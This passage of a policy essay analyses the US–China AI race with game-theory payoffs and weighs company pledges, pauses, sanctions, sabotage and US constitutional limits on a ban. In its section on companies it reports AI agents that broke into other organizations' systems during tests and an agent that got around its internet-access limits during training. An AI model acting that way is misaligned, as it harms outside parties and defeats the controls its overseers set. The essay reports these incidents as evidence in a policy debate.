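In the last column a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If *q* is the chance that the rival will race, holding back is the better choice when

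3 × (1 − *q*) − 2 × *q* ≥ 1.2 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q*

so *q* can be as high as 64 percent. Inspections help here because they give each country evidence that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma that evidence achieves nothing without a penalty, since racing pays even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

Whether a country does better to stay out of a race also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If a race between two countries had more than a one-in-three chance of ending in loss of control, a country would do better to stay out even while its rival raced. If the second racer adds little danger, as in the table, staying out makes sense only when the rival will probably stay out too.

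These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why restraint depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that sees no danger still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Its rival will expect this and race too, because it loses 1 point by racing and 2 by holding back.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. They accept for the sake of argument that it may arrive soon and could let the country that owns it dominate all others.

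Their first objection is that racing makes AI more dangerous. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behavior are also much less useful when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. Even a perfectly obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its owner misused it, or if a rival that expected to lose the race started a war to prevent it. AI that located missiles and submarines could make a nuclear first strike look feasible, so governments would keep their weapons ready to launch at the slightest warning.

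They also think a lead in AI is less valuable than it looks. A country a few months ahead may be unable to dominate any other, and its rivals can steal the weights of its best model or sabotage its data centers. Rapid self-improvement could produce a much longer lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the system.

To reflect these points, the two philosophers cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race and from 4 to 3 when one races alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and does equally well either way if its rival holds back, so a cautious government would still race. It has a reason to hold back only when the philosophers raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation. Their case therefore depends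 on cooperation working, which the skeptic doubts.

A supporter of racing can also reply that a determined rival creates most of the danger anyway, so a country that joins in adds only a little to the risk of losing control of AI and greatly reduces the risk of falling under the rival's power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races gives its rival a reason to follow. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They also argue that no AGI race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers gave their best models away.

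That answer is weaker when a government has announced that it wants to win the race. It is still a good argument against treating the race as inevitable, because each government judges how likely its rival is to race partly by what that rival says.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump spent most of 2026 opposing restrictions. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After the summit, he compared fears of AI to a hoax and said the United States should not cooperate with China on the technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

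The same summit nevertheless set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' announcements, which commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", not to slow down. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

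On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could matter more than this modest wording suggests, because if American and Chinese officials saw the same model escape its controls, both might come to believe in the danger. That shared belief would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

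On November 19, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI. In the same speech he said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he rejected "globalist regulation", which would presumably include a treaty, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "robust regulation".

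The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). He told NBC that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported.

The most specific result of the talks was an understanding that people must always take part in major military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement afterward, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article also cites a narrower precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

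Chinese authorities have described the danger more openly than Trump has. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

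China is behaving more like a competitor trying to catch up. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the developers and regulators of the leading Chinese models will not slow down while the United States improves its own. Some Chinese engineers see the threat as distant because they think they trail American laboratories by months or more. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". An immediate ban would also keep China behind for as long as it lasted, much as Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb.

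The record of 2026 therefore supports the skeptic's claim that the two governments will not agree, at least under their present leaders. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they never will. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to endorsing minimal ones in two months, and there is pressure in Congress for more. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

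### What companies have promised and done

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race game predicts this outcome when a company promises to hold back whatever its rivals do.

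Several months later, companies did stop some of their work. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in badly configured tests, and the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved a release planned for October.

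These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. No law required them, and rivals did not all stop at the same time. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The pauses also sacrificed much less progress than a ban would. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, whereas giving up AI in research might reduce a leading laboratory's annual progress by about 40 percent. METR still found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as in the earlier period.

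Both companies say they would accept some limits. OpenAI says fully autonomous RSI is not yet possible and should wait until developers can do it safely, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026). Like Khanna's definition, this limit would not restrict today's automated research. It also raises the question of who decides when RSI is safe. OpenAI also proposes common international standards, including ways to assess systems that can automate research.

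Anthropic has called for a verifiable option to pause, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. These positions are compatible if the company wants to prepare for an emergency without stopping now. A company would also ask for such an option if it were in a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. It could safely hold back only if it could check that its rivals were doing the same.

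The closest thing to a common commitment is the accord that Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four requirements: controls on each model, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the board committees should also meet by January 31.

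The accord is voluntary and does not limit self-modification or the pace of research. It could still make a later restriction easier to enforce, because outside auditors would already know how the companies work. It also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Penalties and force

In the first version of the game, a government that sees no danger gains 1 point by racing while its rival holds back. A 20 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 5 points would cancel that gain, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Governments have several ways to impose such a penalty, and each could cause new problems.

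Prison sentences can deter people whom a cooperating government can arrest, but not researchers whose own government ordered the work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow sentences of up to 20 years, but studies of crime generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A 20-year term with a 5 percent chance of conviction amounts to an expected sentence of one year. Long sentences can also discourage confessions, because a researcher who has already broken the law risks prison by reporting the project. An amnesty for the first project member to come forward would reduce that problem.

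Export controls can deny chips to a country that refuses to join, though smuggling has weakened them. They can also convince that country that safety is an excuse to hold it back. In July Xi told a national AI conference that countries should oppose putting one country's security above that of others, which Mint interprets as a criticism of American chip controls. He has also pushed for a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry. If China succeeds, foreign suppliers would have less power to enforce a ban, and inspectors could no longer trace its chips through foreign factories.

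Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions would be most credible against small countries. Sanctions on the United States or China would also do great damage to the countries imposing them, and a government might doubt that its trading partners would accept that damage. Sanctions also take time to work, and a covert AI project might need only months. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb despite sanctions.

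In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to disable any rival project that approaches superintelligence. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles only as a last resort.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that missiles would remain a last resort. Companies and governments will protect important data centers better as the stakes rise, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix security flaws. If hacking and sabotage stop working, only a military attack is left. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believes that a forbidden system is inside, and the target might be a nuclear power. The threat of attack also works only if every government understands that building a forbidden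 system will bring one.

Even successful attacks would only delay AI, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centers unnecessary. The two philosophers therefore leave open whether governments should adopt this strategy. They note that an unrestricted race also increases the danger of nuclear war, and that a few years of delay could give negotiators time to reach an agreement. But an attack could also destroy the trust that inspections need, and it would not destroy model weights already copied elsewhere.

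### What American law allows

A ban on writing or publishing algorithms would be harder to defend under the US Constitution than a cap on training runs. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have held that computer code can be speech. A cap on training runs restricts what people do with machines, much as Congress restricts many dangerous activities.

The main cases on restricting the publication of code concerned encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without an export license. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

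The government can still regulate protected speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did when run. By that reasoning, Congress could probably ban running a self-improving system, and perhaps distributing a working one. A paper explaining how such a system might work would have stronger protection.

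Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", as lawyers call it, which means it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without classified documents. In 1979 the government sued under the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

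Congress could write a similar law for dangerous AI methods, but it would be harder to apply. The government created most nuclear weapons research and could classify it from the beginning. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and most of them work for companies and universities. A secrecy law would also need to identify the dangerous ideas, and officials might have to reveal something about an idea to explain why nobody may publish it. Licensing large data centers raises fewer of these problems, so an American ban would probably restrict large projects more effectively than theoretical work.

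### Whether lasting enforcement needs a surveillance state

Some critics fear that a ban could be enforced only by a government more dangerous than the research itself. The AI researcher Nora Belrose worries that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Without one, he expects the pause to fail in the long run, because research could move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms could eventually let someone build AGI on a personal computer.

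The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one. Barnett himself has suggested that existing institutions might hold back AI research for 50 years by gradually tightening regulation, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Many supporters of a ban want one that lasts decades at most, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they would oppose permanent enforcement.

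MIRI replies that rules adopted early would affect few people. Its draft treaty exempts small clusters, so the hardware limits would apply to companies, universities and cloud providers, while ordinary people could keep their computers and phones. That would change once people could train powerful AI on gaming cards, which by the earlier estimate might be possible in only about seven years if algorithms kept improving at their present pace.

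MIRI's reply therefore depends on stopping most research into better algorithms, which could be intrusive to enforce even if it affected few people. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that some researchers might form underground networks to share their results, and that the police should pursue them as seriously as they would people who enrich uranium in a garage. To find such a network without an informant, the police might have to monitor the private messages of many innocent researchers. Rewards for whistleblowers and searches approved by a judge would be less intrusive but would miss more violations.

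A government might also accept a ban that some people can evade. Benson-Tilsen's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* argues that such a law would still slow research, because most researchers want to publish their ideas and to believe that society approves of their work. He suggests making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. He admits he knows almost nothing about policy, but notes that criminal law already considers intent, as when a court distinguishes murder from an accidental killing.

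This would work best on universities and public companies, where people need publications, salaries and investors. It would have little effect on a secret state project, which can supply its own money and prestige. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that an FBI mandate to investigate AGI projects might discourage research even if prosecutors could charge people only with loosely related crimes. That might well be effective, but it would let officials punish people for research that Congress had not clearly forbidden. A narrow law against specific activities would deter fewer people but be much harder to abuse.
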